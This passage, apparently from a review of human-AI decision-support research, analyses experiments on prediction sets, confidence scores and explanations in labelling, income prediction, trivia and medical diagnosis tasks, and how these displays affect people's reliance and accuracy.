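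In a follow-up on the emotion task with slightly longer sets (2.77 labels on average), accuracy was 56.9%. The drop of 2.2 points could easily be due to chance, but it fits the pattern in the main experiment, because the follow-up had fewer one-label sets and accuracy at any given set length was about the same.

Another follow-up used a weaker model to label the objects, and its top label was right 61.1% of the time. Its sets helped people much less than the stronger model's did, because its confidence was less often high enough to narrow the set to a single label.

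Participants chose an answer from the prediction set about as often as the stated coverage would suggest. This doesn't show that they relied on the sets well, because they may have rejected the wrong ones. Suppose 92 of 100 sets contain the right label and a participant rejects eight sets at random. Her number of rejections matches the coverage, but about seven of the sets she rejects will contain the right label, and she will probably catch at most one of the eight that don't.

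Some results suggest that people followed bad sets. On objects that the model often got wrong, such as bandages, batteries and buckets, people with prediction sets tended to do worse than people with no help. On emotions, participants with sets were eight points less accurate than the model's top label, but they couldn't have just copied that label, because the display identified it only when the set had a single member.

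### A thousand labels and corrupted photographs

Zhang and colleagues used a much harder task. Their 600 participants (599 after one exclusion) each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels with the help of a search tool. A quarter had no advice, and another quarter saw the classifier's top label with its score. A third group saw the top ten labels with their scores, and the rest saw a prediction set, which listed its labels in order of the classifier's confidence but without scores. Each correct answer earned 25 cents.

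Four of each participant's 16 photographs were clear. The researchers had corrupted the other 12 with heavy blur, snow or frost, which were absent from the classifier's calibration data. They also balanced photographs that were easy for the classifier against ones that were hard for it. A photograph was hard if the classifier gave the true label a probability below about 49%. The top label was therefore right on every easy photograph, a little under half of the hard clear ones and almost none of the hard corrupted ones.

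The table shows estimated accuracy for the groups that have exact figures in the text. The number in brackets is the share of displays that contained the right label.

| Photographs | Average set length | No advice | Top label | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, hard, shorter sets | 8 | similar to top label | 55.6% (40%) | 64.5% (100%) | 74.2% (90%) |
| Corrupted, easy | 17 | shown only in a chart | 89.6% (100%) | 85.7% (100%) | 79.5% (100%) |
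| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 23.6% | 16.9% (0%) | 36.3% (60%) | 45.1% (90%) |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 91 | 52.2% | 40.9% (10%) | 30.1% (20%) | 51.1% (90%) |

On easy corrupted photographs, every display included the right label, but people shown prediction sets chose it ten percentage points less often than people shown only the top label. The extra labels probably gave them more chances to choose a wrong one. On hard clear photographs, sets that averaged eight labels seem to have helped, but accuracy fell to 52.8% when the sets averaged about 52 labels.

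The hard corrupted photographs show over-reliance most clearly. In the group with longer prediction sets, people with no advice were right 52.2% of the time. Showing the top ten labels with their scores lowered accuracy to 30.1%, because only a fifth of the lists contained the right label. Showing a single label, which was almost always wrong, lowered it to 40.9%. People shown prediction sets did as well as people with no advice.

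Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that sets had an advantage on corrupted photographs, especially when the sets were short, but in their results section they describe an advantage regardless of length. Both can be right, depending on the comparison. Compared with no advice, shorter sets raised accuracy on hard corrupted photographs by about 21 points, while longer sets did not raise it. Compared with the top-ten list, shorter sets raised accuracy by nine points and longer sets by 21, because the list did so badly on the photographs that had longer sets.

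These figures depend heavily on the choice of photographs, since each group had only ten. People with no advice did far better on the hard corrupted photographs with longer sets (52.2%) than on those with shorter sets (23.6%), even though the classifier was more uncertain about the photographs with longer sets. The statistical model allows for differences between participants but not between individual photographs, so its intervals don't show how much the results might change with ten different photographs in each group.

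The choice of photographs also favoured prediction sets. The sets were meant to contain the right label for 95% of photographs. They contained it for about 95% of the 40 corrupted photographs in the experiment, but for only about 80% of all photographs with the five kinds of corruption. The experiment therefore shows how people use sets that keep their intended coverage in bad conditions, which sets often fail to do.

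The effect of lower coverage on accuracy depends on whether people look beyond the set. On corrupted photographs, 48% of participants with prediction sets took every answer from the set, compared with 25% of those with top-ten lists. This was reasonable because coverage was high. If 20% of the sets had lacked the right label, participants who answered only from the sets would have got at least 20% of their answers wrong.

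At the end, participants said how much they would pay to use the same display for another 16 photographs. The average was $1.84 for the top-ten list, $1.78 for the prediction set and $1.70 for the single label. The displays had raised earnings by only 86 to 98 cents, so people overvalued all three by roughly the same amount. They were willing to pay most for the top-ten list, although prediction sets had raised earnings the most.

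### Why the two experiments disagree

The biggest difference between the experiments is probably the list each used for comparison. Cresswell and colleagues gave people three labels without order or scores, so a weakly supported label looked as good as the best one. A prediction set that left out the weak label gave people information they had no other way to get. Zhang and colleagues compared prediction sets, which varied in length and had no scores, with a top-ten list whose scores already marked the weak labels. Neither study tested a prediction set that displayed its scores.

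The sets also differed greatly in length. Cresswell's participants chose from 10 or 20 possible labels and typically saw one to three suggestions, fewer on average than in the fixed list. Zhang's participants chose from 1,000 possible labels, and many of their sets were longer than the top-ten list. One-label sets helped people most in Cresswell's experiment, but they were less common in Zhang's than they would be in ordinary use because Zhang's team deliberately balanced short and long sets.

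Only Cresswell and colleagues matched how often the two displays contained the right label. On Zhang's hard corrupted photographs, 90% of the prediction sets contained it, compared with 60% or 20% of the top-ten lists. The sets' advantage there may come from including the right label more often rather than from what their length signals, so a longer fixed list might have helped just as much.

On clear photographs, where the classifier worked as intended, people's accuracy hardly differed between displays. It was 74% with the top label, 76% with the top ten and 73% with prediction sets, compared with 53% without advice. Copying the classifier's top label every time would also have scored 73%. Zhang's results give designers who already show a ranked list with reliable scores little reason to switch to prediction sets. The case for switching is stronger when an interface shows a fixed number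 of suggestions without scores.

### Making people choose from the set

If people sometimes reject good sets and accept bad ones, a designer could require them to choose from the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people and a version of VGG-19, the network used in the experiment with green shading. Participants sorted images into 16 categories. In the strict version, they had to pick a label from the prediction set. In the lenient version, they could also choose "Other" and then pick any label outside the set.

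On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. The strict version led to higher accuracy than the lenient one at every coverage level in the useful range, even though a person using the strict version always fails when the right label is missing from the prediction set.

For example, suppose 95 of 100 sets contain the right label, so an "Other" option can help only with the remaining five. If people use it to label two of those five correctly, but also choose a label outside the set on three images they would otherwise have got right, they get one fewer answer right overall. People benefit from the option only if they can recognize sets that lack the right label, and such sets are rare enough that even occasionally rejecting a good set cancels the gain.

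Under the strict version, accuracy can't exceed coverage. But raising coverage makes the sets longer, and people in the experiment were less accurate with longer sets unless the images were very easy. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore tune coverage to the people using the system. Their algorithm tries different levels and learns from each answer, on the assumption that someone who finds the right label in a set of five, for example, would also have found it in any smaller set that contained it. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites a different method, a greedy algorithm whose sets improved people's accuracy compared with standard conformal sets.

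Even when average accuracy rises, some people may do worse on particular items. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) notes that an expert required to choose from a prediction set may mislabel an item she would have labelled correctly alone, and describes a search for thresholds that limit how often this happens.

Average coverage can be high even when coverage for a rare species is poor. If the prediction sets for a rare orchid include its name only 30% of the time, at least 70% of the orchid's records will be wrong under a strict interface, however good the botanist. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) studies this problem on large collections of plants and animals, using simulated users. One simulated expert always recognizes the right label if the set includes it, so its accuracy on each species equals the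 coverage for that species. Adjusting the scores raised accuracy on the species with the lowest coverage and only slightly lowered it on those with the highest.

A more recent experiment applied forced choice to actions instead of labels. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. At each step, an AI agent narrowed the available actions, and the player had to choose from those left. Players with this help outperformed unaided players by about 30% and the agent playing alone by just over 2%. Most of the gain therefore came from the agent, which would have beaten unaided players by about 27% on its own. Even this small improvement over the agent contrasts with the labelling experiments, where many people would have done better by copying the model.

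## Confidence percentages in an income-prediction task

When a model chooses between two answers, the interface can show its answer with a confidence score, and the user then follows the model or overrules it. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, studied this decision with a model that predicts people's incomes. Showing the scores changed which predictions people followed, but their final answers were no more accurate.

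### Guessing a stranger's income

The 72 participants, all Mechanical Turk workers, saw profiles from the 1994 US census and predicted whether each person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status, and showed how many in 10 people with each attribute earned more than that amount. For one married manager aged 50, the figures were 5 in 10 for his type of occupation and 4 in 10 for people of about his age. Participants had to combine the eight figures themselves.

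Participants practised on 20 profiles and then judged 40 more, gaining 5 cents for each right answer and losing 2 cents for each wrong one. For each profile, they made their own prediction, saw some information from the model, and chose between their prediction and the model's. Then they learned whether each prediction was right.

The researchers varied three things, which gave eight groups of nine people. Half the participants saw the model's confidence score, stated as how many times out of 10 it was correct on similar people. Half saw the model's prediction, while the others had to decide whether to hand the case over to the model without seeing it. Half worked with a model trained without marital status, the most informative attribute, and knew that they had this information and the model didn't.

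The scores were well calibrated, although rounding made a score of 96% look like certainty ("10 times out of 10"). Zhang and colleagues drew eight profiles from each ten-point score range between 50% and 100% to get enough doubtful cases. This lowered the model's accuracy from about 84% to 75%. Participants working without the model were right 65% of the time.

### More selective trust, same accuracy

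Zhang and colleagues measured trust by how often participants agreed with the model and how often they switched to its prediction after disagreeing. For participants who couldn't see the prediction, the switch percentage measured how often they handed the case over to the model.

Participants who saw scores switched to the model's prediction more often overall (p = 0.035), and the increase came from predictions with scores above 80%. Between 50% and 80% the score made little difference, and below 60% it seems to have made people slightly less willing to switch. Without scores, people switched about equally often at every level of confidence, so they evidently hadn't worked out where the model was reliable, even though they had feedback on every case.

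The pattern was the same whether or not people could see the prediction. This is a demanding test because people who hand over a case without seeing the prediction can't check whether it looks sensible. But the switch percentage covers only disagreements in one situation and all cases in the other, so the lack of a significant difference between the two percentages doesn't show that people trusted the model equally in both.

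The display succeeded by the standards of the earlier experiments, because people trusted the model more when it was more likely to be right. But the accuracy of final answers did not differ significantly between people who saw scores and people who didn't.

Part of the reason is that people and the model seldom disagreed on the high-confidence cases, so the scores could change few answers. Suppose a participant disagrees with the model on 4 of the 16 profiles that score above 80%, and the display leads her to switch on three of them instead of two. If the model is right on 80% of such disagreements, the extra switch gains her 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of a correct answer on average, or 1.5 percentage points over 40 profiles. An experiment of this size could easily miss that gain, because even if all the judgements were independent, the comparison between the 36 people with scores and the 36 without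 would have a margin of error of about three points either way.

The low-confidence cases offered no gain either, because participants found them hard too. Participants were less accurate than the model at every level of the model's confidence, though the gap was smaller when that confidence was low.

### When overruling the model helps

It is tempting to think that people should follow the model when its score is high and use their own judgement when it is low. The second half of that advice is sound only if their own judgement is better than the model's on the low-scoring cases. If a person replaces the model's answer on *n* low-confidence cases, the change in the number of correct answers is

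$$\text{gain} = n \times (\text{person's accuracy on those cases} - \text{model's accuracy on those cases})$$

Suppose a model has low confidence in 30 of 100 cases and is right in 55% of those 30, or 16.5 cases. A person who decides those 30 cases instead and is right in 75% of them gets 22.5 right, a gain of 6. If the person is right in only 55%, the total doesn't change, and at 45% it falls by 3.

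A person who is less accurate than the model overall can still improve the results. Suppose 30 of 100 cases are doubtful, and the model gets 63 of the other 70 right and 79.5 right overall. Someone who is right 75% of the time on every kind of case would raise the total to 85.5 by taking over the 30 doubtful cases, but lower it to 75 by taking over all 100. She therefore needs the confidence scores to choose which cases to take over, and they help only if they pick out cases where she is more accurate than the model.

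The calculation assumes that she replaces every answer in the low-confidence group. Someone who can also tell which of her own answers are good could do better, even if she is no more accurate than the model on average. Suppose she and the model are each right on 55% of the 30 cases and make their errors independently. They will disagree on about 15 cases. Because there are only two possible answers, one of them must be right in each of those cases, and each will be right in about half. If she could always tell which of them was right, she would get about 7 more cases correct than the model alone. If she and the model make the same mistakes, they never disagree, so she cannot improve on the model this way.

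Zhang and colleagues suspect that their participants were close to that last situation, which they call aligned error boundaries. The chances in the profile table came from the same data used to train the model, so people had no separate source of knowledge. Some groups saw one attribute that the model didn't, marital status, but it added little information. Removing it lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, presumably because the other attributes carried much of the same information. A better test would give people useful information that the model can't infer, as when a doctor has examined the patient and the model has only the record.

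People must also know when they are likely to be right. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), a later experiment with the same census data, notes that lay people's confidence in their income predictions can be poorly calibrated. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) relies less on self-assessment. Its system models how a person decides from their first 20 decisions, so that it can compare the person's likelihood of being correct on a new case with the AI's.

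### Explanations in place of scores

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the score with a bar chart showing how much each attribute raised or lowered the prediction. They recruited nine new people and compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that saw scores and one that saw only the prediction.

The explanation charts had no detectable effect on switching compared with the bare prediction (p = 0.66), and people who saw them switched equally often at high and low confidence. People who saw scores clearly switched more often than either of the other groups. Accuracy again did not differ significantly between groups, though it was lowest with the charts. With only nine people per group, the experiment can't rule out a modest effect of the charts.

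In principle, people could work out the model's confidence from the chart. Suppose marital status contributes +1.2, occupation +0.6 and education −0.8, and the starting value for an average person is −0.9. The total is +0.1, which the sigmoid function converts to a probability of about 52%. A reader who adds up the bars can see that the prediction is close to 50/50. Zhang and colleagues think that most people instead checked whether the longest bars made sense. An explanation such as "high income, mainly because he is married" sounds equally reasonable whether the model's confidence is 52% or 95%.

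More recent evidence on explanations points the same way. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although their confidence had risen. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most of the available benefit went unused. (The test statistics imply only about 27 participants.)

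An explanation could instead describe the model's mistakes. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) describes a decision tree trained to predict where an income model would be right or wrong. From its branches, a user can see which kinds of people the model tends to get wrong. Participants in the 2020 experiment had to infer this from individual scores.

### Confidence beside a track record

Outside the laboratory, people usually know more about a model than its confidence, such as its advertised accuracy or how it has performed so far. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, examined how people combine this information with the model's confidence. Their 1,224 participants read profiles from real speed-dating events and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. They answered alone, saw a model's prediction with its confidence score, and answered again. They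 also rated how likely the model was to be right.

Each participant saw a model with either low confidence scores (0.5 to 0.8) or high ones (0.8 to 1), and a stated accuracy on past data of either 60% or 90%. After 20 profiles, participants learned that the model had been right on either 55% or 95% of them. They then judged 20 more profiles. Everybody saw the same predictions for these, and 16 were right.

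The table gives each signal's effect in the second half as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. A dash means no detectable effect.

| Effect on | High rather than low confidence | Stated accuracy of 90% rather than 60% | Observed accuracy of 95% rather than 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the prediction was right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement with the model | – | 0.15 | 0.35 |
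| Switching to the model's answer | – | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-rated trust | – | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

High confidence percentages made people believe the predictions more but did not make them follow the predictions more. There were weak, unreliable signs of an effect on behaviour before people saw the model's record. After they saw it, the record influenced their behaviour far more than the percentages did.

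Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may switch only when their belief in the model passes some threshold. In the first half, with the model that was right 55% of the time, high scores raised average belief by 7 points, which could easily leave most people on the same side of that threshold. The belief ratings may also exaggerate the effect of the scores, because participants gave a number between 0 and 1 just after reading the model's number between 0 and 1, and may have anchored on it.

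The two studies tested different effects, so these results don't contradict the income experiment. In the income task, each person saw scores from 50% to 100% and could compare cases, whereas each participant in the dating task saw only high scores or only low ones. The dating task therefore shows whether people follow a model more when its confidence is generally high, but not whether they follow the same model more on the cases where its confidence is higher, which is the purpose of a confidence display.

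Participants may have been right to ignore the scores, since no one should take them literally when a model gives every prediction at least 80% confidence but is right 55% of the time. But participants also relied heavily on a small sample. A record of 11 right out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy from about a third to three-quarters. People who had seen that record followed the second set of predictions less than people who had seen 19 out of 20, although both groups saw the same predictions, which were 80% correct. Participants alone were right on only 63% of these profiles, so many of them would have gained by following the model more. All four measures concern trust and reliance, so the results don't show how the signals affected final accuracy.

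### Unsure people and confident models

The income study by Papantonis and Belle, cited earlier on the difference between trust and reliance, also tested confidence scores and explanations together. The 2025 journal version reports a wider gap between the trust and reliance ratings than the 2023 version did. When people switched, reliance ratings rose by 66% and trust ratings by 8%. One group saw only the model's prediction. A second also saw the confidence score, a third saw the score and the model's success rates for each income class, and a fourth saw all of this plus charts of the model's reasons.

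The researchers chose cases on which people and the model would be about equally accurate, at around 75%. They also balanced the cases by whether people found them easy or hard and whether the model was confident. Of the four groups, only the three shown scores finished significantly above 75%. Papantonis and Belle conclude that uncertainty estimates are enough to improve accuracy.

The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. The group with no scores improved the most from first to final answers. It ended lower because it had started lower. And when people in that group switched to the model's answer, they were right 70% of the time, compared with 67% for people who also saw the score and less than 60% in the two groups with more information. If the scores had helped people choose when to switch, we would expect the opposite. (The paper also credits the 2020 experiment with showing that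 confidence scores improve joint accuracy, which it did not find.)

In this study, the model's advice raised accuracy mainly when the person was unsure and the model was confident. This happened in three of the four groups, including the one that couldn't see the model's confidence. People who doubt their own answer are willing to switch, and in these cases the model's answer is usually worth switching to. When people were sure and the model wasn't, the advice changed almost nothing.

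Scores affected how much people said they relied on the model. Among people who saw only the score, reliance ratings were 19% higher on confident predictions than on doubtful ones. In the groups with more information, the ratings hardly varied. Explanations helped people understand the model. About 64% of those who saw the charts could name the attribute that mattered most in a particular prediction, and nobody in the other groups could. But the people who saw the charts were no better at spotting wrong predictions, and when both they and the model were confident, their accuracy fell slightly after they saw the model's advice.

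Showing people the model's success rate for each class may have misled them. The group that saw these rates became more willing to accept predictions of a low income and more wary of predictions of a high one, because the model had a 91% success rate for low incomes and a much lower one for high incomes. Papantonis and Belle treat this as a benefit. But they define the success rate as recall, the share of actual low earners that the model identifies, rather than the share of its low-income predictions that are right.

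The class with the higher recall can have the less accurate predictions. Half of the experiment's profiles were of high earners, and the model was right on 75% of the cases. If its recall for low earners was also 91% on these profiles, its recall for high earners must have been about 59%. Out of 100 profiles, it would label 34 people as high earners and be right about 29.5 of them (87%). It would label 66 as low earners and be right about 45.5 (69%). Its high-income predictions would then be safer to follow. That would explain why people who saw the success rates were right on only 58% of their switches, though the recall on the chosen profiles may have differed.

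### Trivia teams with two AI advisers

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied experts in trivia, where people and AI systems tend to fail on different questions. Nine teams, with 23 experienced players in total, competed with the help of 16 AI agents built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed. Across the tournaments, the teams made 1,440 decisions about whether to take the agents' advice. Each time, a team gave its own answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer.

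The teams' accuracy rose from 42.8% at first to 81.7% at the end, beating the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the better of the two agents' answers. The income experiment produced no such gain. Here the gain came where people and machines had complementary knowledge, as the question writers had intended.

The confidence scores seem to have contributed little, and they did not strongly predict whether a team would switch. One of the researchers, an experienced trivia player, watched the recordings and noted the reasons teams gave for their revisions. In the 682 revisions that offered a real choice and at least one correct answer, teams mostly followed the two agents when they agreed (55%) or relied on their own knowledge (34%). They went by confidence in 11 cases (1.6%) and were right in 6 of them. (The main text gives slightly different figures of 2.2% and 52.3%.) Eleven cases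 are too few to establish that confidence was useless as a guide, and the recordings can't show whether a score influenced someone who didn't mention it.

A confidence score is also harder to use when there are two advisers. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent said carbon with 93% confidence, and another correctly said nitrogen with 87%. The agents were built differently, so the higher score didn't mean a better answer. The team had already answered nitrogen and didn't change its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific clues were more useful, and made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

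Teams also had to decide in advance whether to let an agent answer other questions on its own, a choice much like the blind delegation in the income task. They could mute an agent they no longer trusted. An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team would mute it, just as track record mattered most in the dating experiment. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, although they usually did it too late.

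Gor and colleagues report that teams switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 1.7% of the 666 cases where they started out right. But in 604 of those cases, at least one agent agreed with the team. In the 62 cases where neither agent agreed, teams abandoned the right answer 13% of the time. Every team saw confidence scores throughout, so the tournament can't show whether hiding them would have changed that figure.

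## Class probabilities shown to doctors

People in the income experiment knew little beyond what was in the model's data. Doctors have years of training and often a patient in front of them, so they should be better at noticing when a model's label is wrong. But their mistakes do more harm, since a wrong label can lead to a missed cancer or needless surgery.

### Seven probabilities or one

In 2020, Philipp Tschandl and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Medicine* in which 302 raters from 41 countries diagnosed pigmented skin lesions. The raters were 169 dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents, 38 primary care physicians and 18 others, according to *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a review of such studies by Krakowski, Kim and colleagues (2024). Each test had 28 magnified photographs. For each one, raters chose among seven diagnoses, including melanoma, basal cell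 carcinoma and ordinary mole, then saw one kind of support and could change their answer.

Some raters saw the classifier's probability for each of the seven diagnoses. Others saw a single probability that the lesion was malignant, or photographs of similar lesions that the classifier had retrieved. The researchers also tested support based on other people's answers.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Salinas, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2024) reports that raters' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77% when they saw all seven class probabilities. Accuracy did not improve when they saw a single probability of malignancy.

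The likely reason is that doctors can't use the probability of malignancy to tell one cancer from another. Suppose the classifier gives one lesion a 60% probability of melanoma, 30% of basal cell carcinoma and 10% of a mole, and gives another lesion 30% for melanoma, 60% for basal cell carcinoma and 10% for a mole. Both lesions have a 90% probability of being malignant. A doctor deciding between the two cancers learns nothing from that number, but the full list shows that melanoma is more probable for the first lesion and basal cell carcinoma for the second.

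A doctor who only has to decide whether a lesion is malignant needs the list less. Krakowski and colleagues pooled five studies of that simpler task. Clinicians caught 84.2% of cancers with AI support and 73.0% without it, and they recognized about the same share of benign lesions (79.6% with support, 78.4% without). The studies used several kinds of AI output, so they don't test the malignancy percentage on its own.

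A label shown without its probability can even hide that the model considers another diagnosis more likely. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* followed the first 1,230 lesions that reached specialist clinics after an AI assessment. The system rarely missed cancers, but the diagnosis it presented matched the final laboratory diagnosis in only 28.6% of cases. One possible explanation is that its designers chose to have it name the more dangerous disease to be safe. It might then label a lesion "melanoma" when it gives melanoma a probability of 5% and a harmless mole 95%.

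### Did doctors beat the classifier?

In Tschandl's study, a rater who copied the classifier's top diagnosis every time would apparently have been more accurate than the average rater with AI support, since Salinas and colleagues put the classifier's own accuracy at 80.3%. The figures for individual raters don't support Krakowski and colleagues' statement that clinicians with AI support were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone.

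The gap may be smaller than it looks. The classifier's average success rate across the seven diagnoses was 77.7%, which is the fairer comparison if rare diseases were more common in the tests than in the full collection. Even then, 77% at best matches the classifier. The claim probably refers to groups, because the University of Queensland's *Human-Artificial intelligence collaborations best for skin cancer diagnosis* (2020) says accuracy was highest when the researchers combined a crowd's judgements with the AI's predictions.

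Specialists in another experiment fell further short of the classifier. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* reports an experiment in which 12 German dermatologists sorted photographs into melanomas and moles, first alone and then with a classifier's label and probability. Their accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6%, but the classifier alone scored 81.9%. With its help, they caught 74.6% of melanomas instead of 59.4%, without mistaking more moles for melanomas.

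### Who gains from good advice

Krakowski and colleagues pooled results by experience level. The table gives d′ for telling cancers from benign lesions, calculated from their pooled rates. This differs from "sensitivity", which in medical papers means the share of cancers caught.

| | Cancers caught, alone → with AI | Benign lesions recognized, alone → with AI | d′ (derived), alone → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
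| Dermatologists | 81.8% → 86.5% | 79.2% → 87.2% | 1.72 → 2.24 |
| Residents | 77.8% → 85.4% | 80.1% → 87.6% | 1.61 → 2.21 |
| Other medical professionals | 66.3% → 79.3% | 70.1% → 80.9% | 0.95 → 1.69 |

All three groups became better at telling cancers from benign lesions. The least experienced group gained the most, and with AI it did about as well as dermatologists did without it. The comparison is rough because each row pools four to seven studies with different classifiers and photographs. The comparison also measures the effect of AI support in general. Only Tschandl's study in the review examined how the form of the output affected doctors' accuracy.

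MedUni Vienna's *Study illustrates huge potential of human-artificial intelligence collaboration in medicine* concludes from Tschandl's experiment that developers should test medical systems both alone and with their typical users, because the benefit depends on the user and on the form of support.

### Who is misled by bad advice

According to Krakowski and colleagues, Tschandl's study is one of two in which clinicians did worse when the AI's recommendation was wrong. A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows more clearly how this varies with experience. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They were given suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build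 trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experts outscored novices by less than three points when the suggestion was right, but by nearly 26 points when it was wrong. Testing with only correct suggestions would have made the novices look almost as good as the experts.

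Still, the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Overall, they were right on about 71% of the last 40 mammograms, and the inexperienced group on about 62%. Copying every suggestion would have been right on 70%. The experiment compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. They also saw no confidence scores, and a low score beside the wrong suggestions might have helped.

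General practitioners were even easier to mislead about skin lesions. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 of them used a fictitious AI tool. Correct advice raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%, but when the tool gave a wrong diagnosis, only 10% rejected it. Those who knew some dermatology did better.

Students reading X-rays show the same asymmetry as the inexperienced radiologists. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that correct feedback, given as a heatmap and a yes-or-no decision, raised accuracy by about 13 points among both students and participants overall. Wrong feedback lowered it by 9.6 points among students and by 4.8 points overall.

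Warning doctors that a system is unreliable doesn't reliably stop them from following its wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, did so even after hearing such a warning.

Doctors also can't rely on their own confidence to alert them to a wrong suggestion. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a support system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. Their confidence did not track the system's accuracy. They seemed somewhat more confident with the system than without it. The paper calls this difference significant, but the p-value of 0.058 is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

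### Low scores on breast scans

None of those experiments on wrong advice shows what doctors do when a score gives them reason to be careful. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) come closer in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, where they asked 28 American clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The AI system was right about 81% of the time.

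The clinicians went through five stages of ten images each, always in the same order. They began without help, then saw the system's label, then its probability for each of the three diagnoses. In the fourth stage, the system also marked where the tumour might be, and in the fifth it showed how its confidence varied across that area. Clinicians rated their trust in each suggestion and their agreement with it. If they disagreed, they gave their own diagnosis.

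Rezaeian and colleagues counted a score as high if the top probability was at least 90% and low otherwise. The table compares the results for high-score and low-score images with those from the stage that showed only a label.

| | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (average 3.03 with label only) | −0.16 (p = 0.023) | +0.10 (p = 0.169) |
| Agreement (average 3.22 with label only) | −0.19 (p = 0.005) | +0.11 (p = 0.121) |
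| Time per image | about 50% longer (p = 0.009) | about 5% shorter (p = 0.818) |
| Accuracy, as published (74% with label only) | −8.7 points (p = 0.675) | −1.5 points (p = 0.020) |

When scores were low, clinicians trusted the suggestion slightly less, agreed with it less and took longer. But there is no sign that the extra care made them more accurate. Rezaeian and colleagues don't report agreement separately for right and wrong suggestions, so the clinicians may have become warier of both.

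According to the paper's abstract, high scores "substantially increased trust" and led to over-reliance, which reduced accuracy. But the increase in trust was small and not significant. The accuracy results are stranger, because the 8.7-point drop with low scores is not significant while the 1.5-point drop with high scores is. This would require the estimate for low scores to be about 30 times less precise than the one for high scores, yet the two estimates are almost equally precise for trust, agreement and time.

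The paper probably swaps two numbers, either the accuracy drops or the p-values. If it swaps the drops, accuracy fell by 8.7 points on images with high scores, and the paper understates its warning. If it swaps the p-values, the significant drop of 8.7 points belongs to images with low scores, and there is no evidence that high scores caused over-reliance. This second explanation seems more natural, since a model should make more mistakes where its confidence is low.

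Even if the numbers were correct, the effect of the scores would still be unclear. The researchers didn't assign high and low scores at random, so images with low scores may have been harder for both the clinicians and the model to read. That could explain the longer times even if the clinicians ignored the percentages. Practice or fatigue could also have affected the later stages.

The added explanations didn't help the clinicians much. Their ratings of mental effort didn't change significantly. Stress rose when the system began marking the tumour's location (p = 0.015), but not significantly when it added only probabilities.

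### Five experts and thirty responses

A blood-cell study tested experts on predictions that the researchers knew to be wrong. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, designed a score that rises when an item looks unusual to the model. A second network tries to rebuild the input from the features that the model extracted, and the score adds up the errors:

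$$\text{uncertainty} = \sum_j w_j\,|x_j - \hat{x}_j|$$

Here $x_j$ is one part of the input, such as a pixel or a patient's age, $\hat{x}_j$ is its reconstruction, and the weight $w_j$ is that part's share of the influence on the prediction. A badly reconstructed part adds little to the score if it hardly affected the prediction. The separate terms also serve as an explanation, because they show which parts of the input the uncertainty comes from. The total isn't a probability, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of error.

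Five medical experts answered nine questions, each about a model's prediction for an image of blood cells. Three predictions were correct with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty and three were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts saw the image, the prediction and the uncertainty score, and said how far they agreed. They then saw which parts of the image had caused the uncertainty, and said whether this changed their confidence in the prediction.

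Before seeing the explanations, the experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent over-reliance. The study supports this, since even one expert accepting a wrong label despite a visible warning shows that warnings can fail. But some of the 12 responses were to predictions with low uncertainty, which carried no warning, and the paper doesn't say how many.

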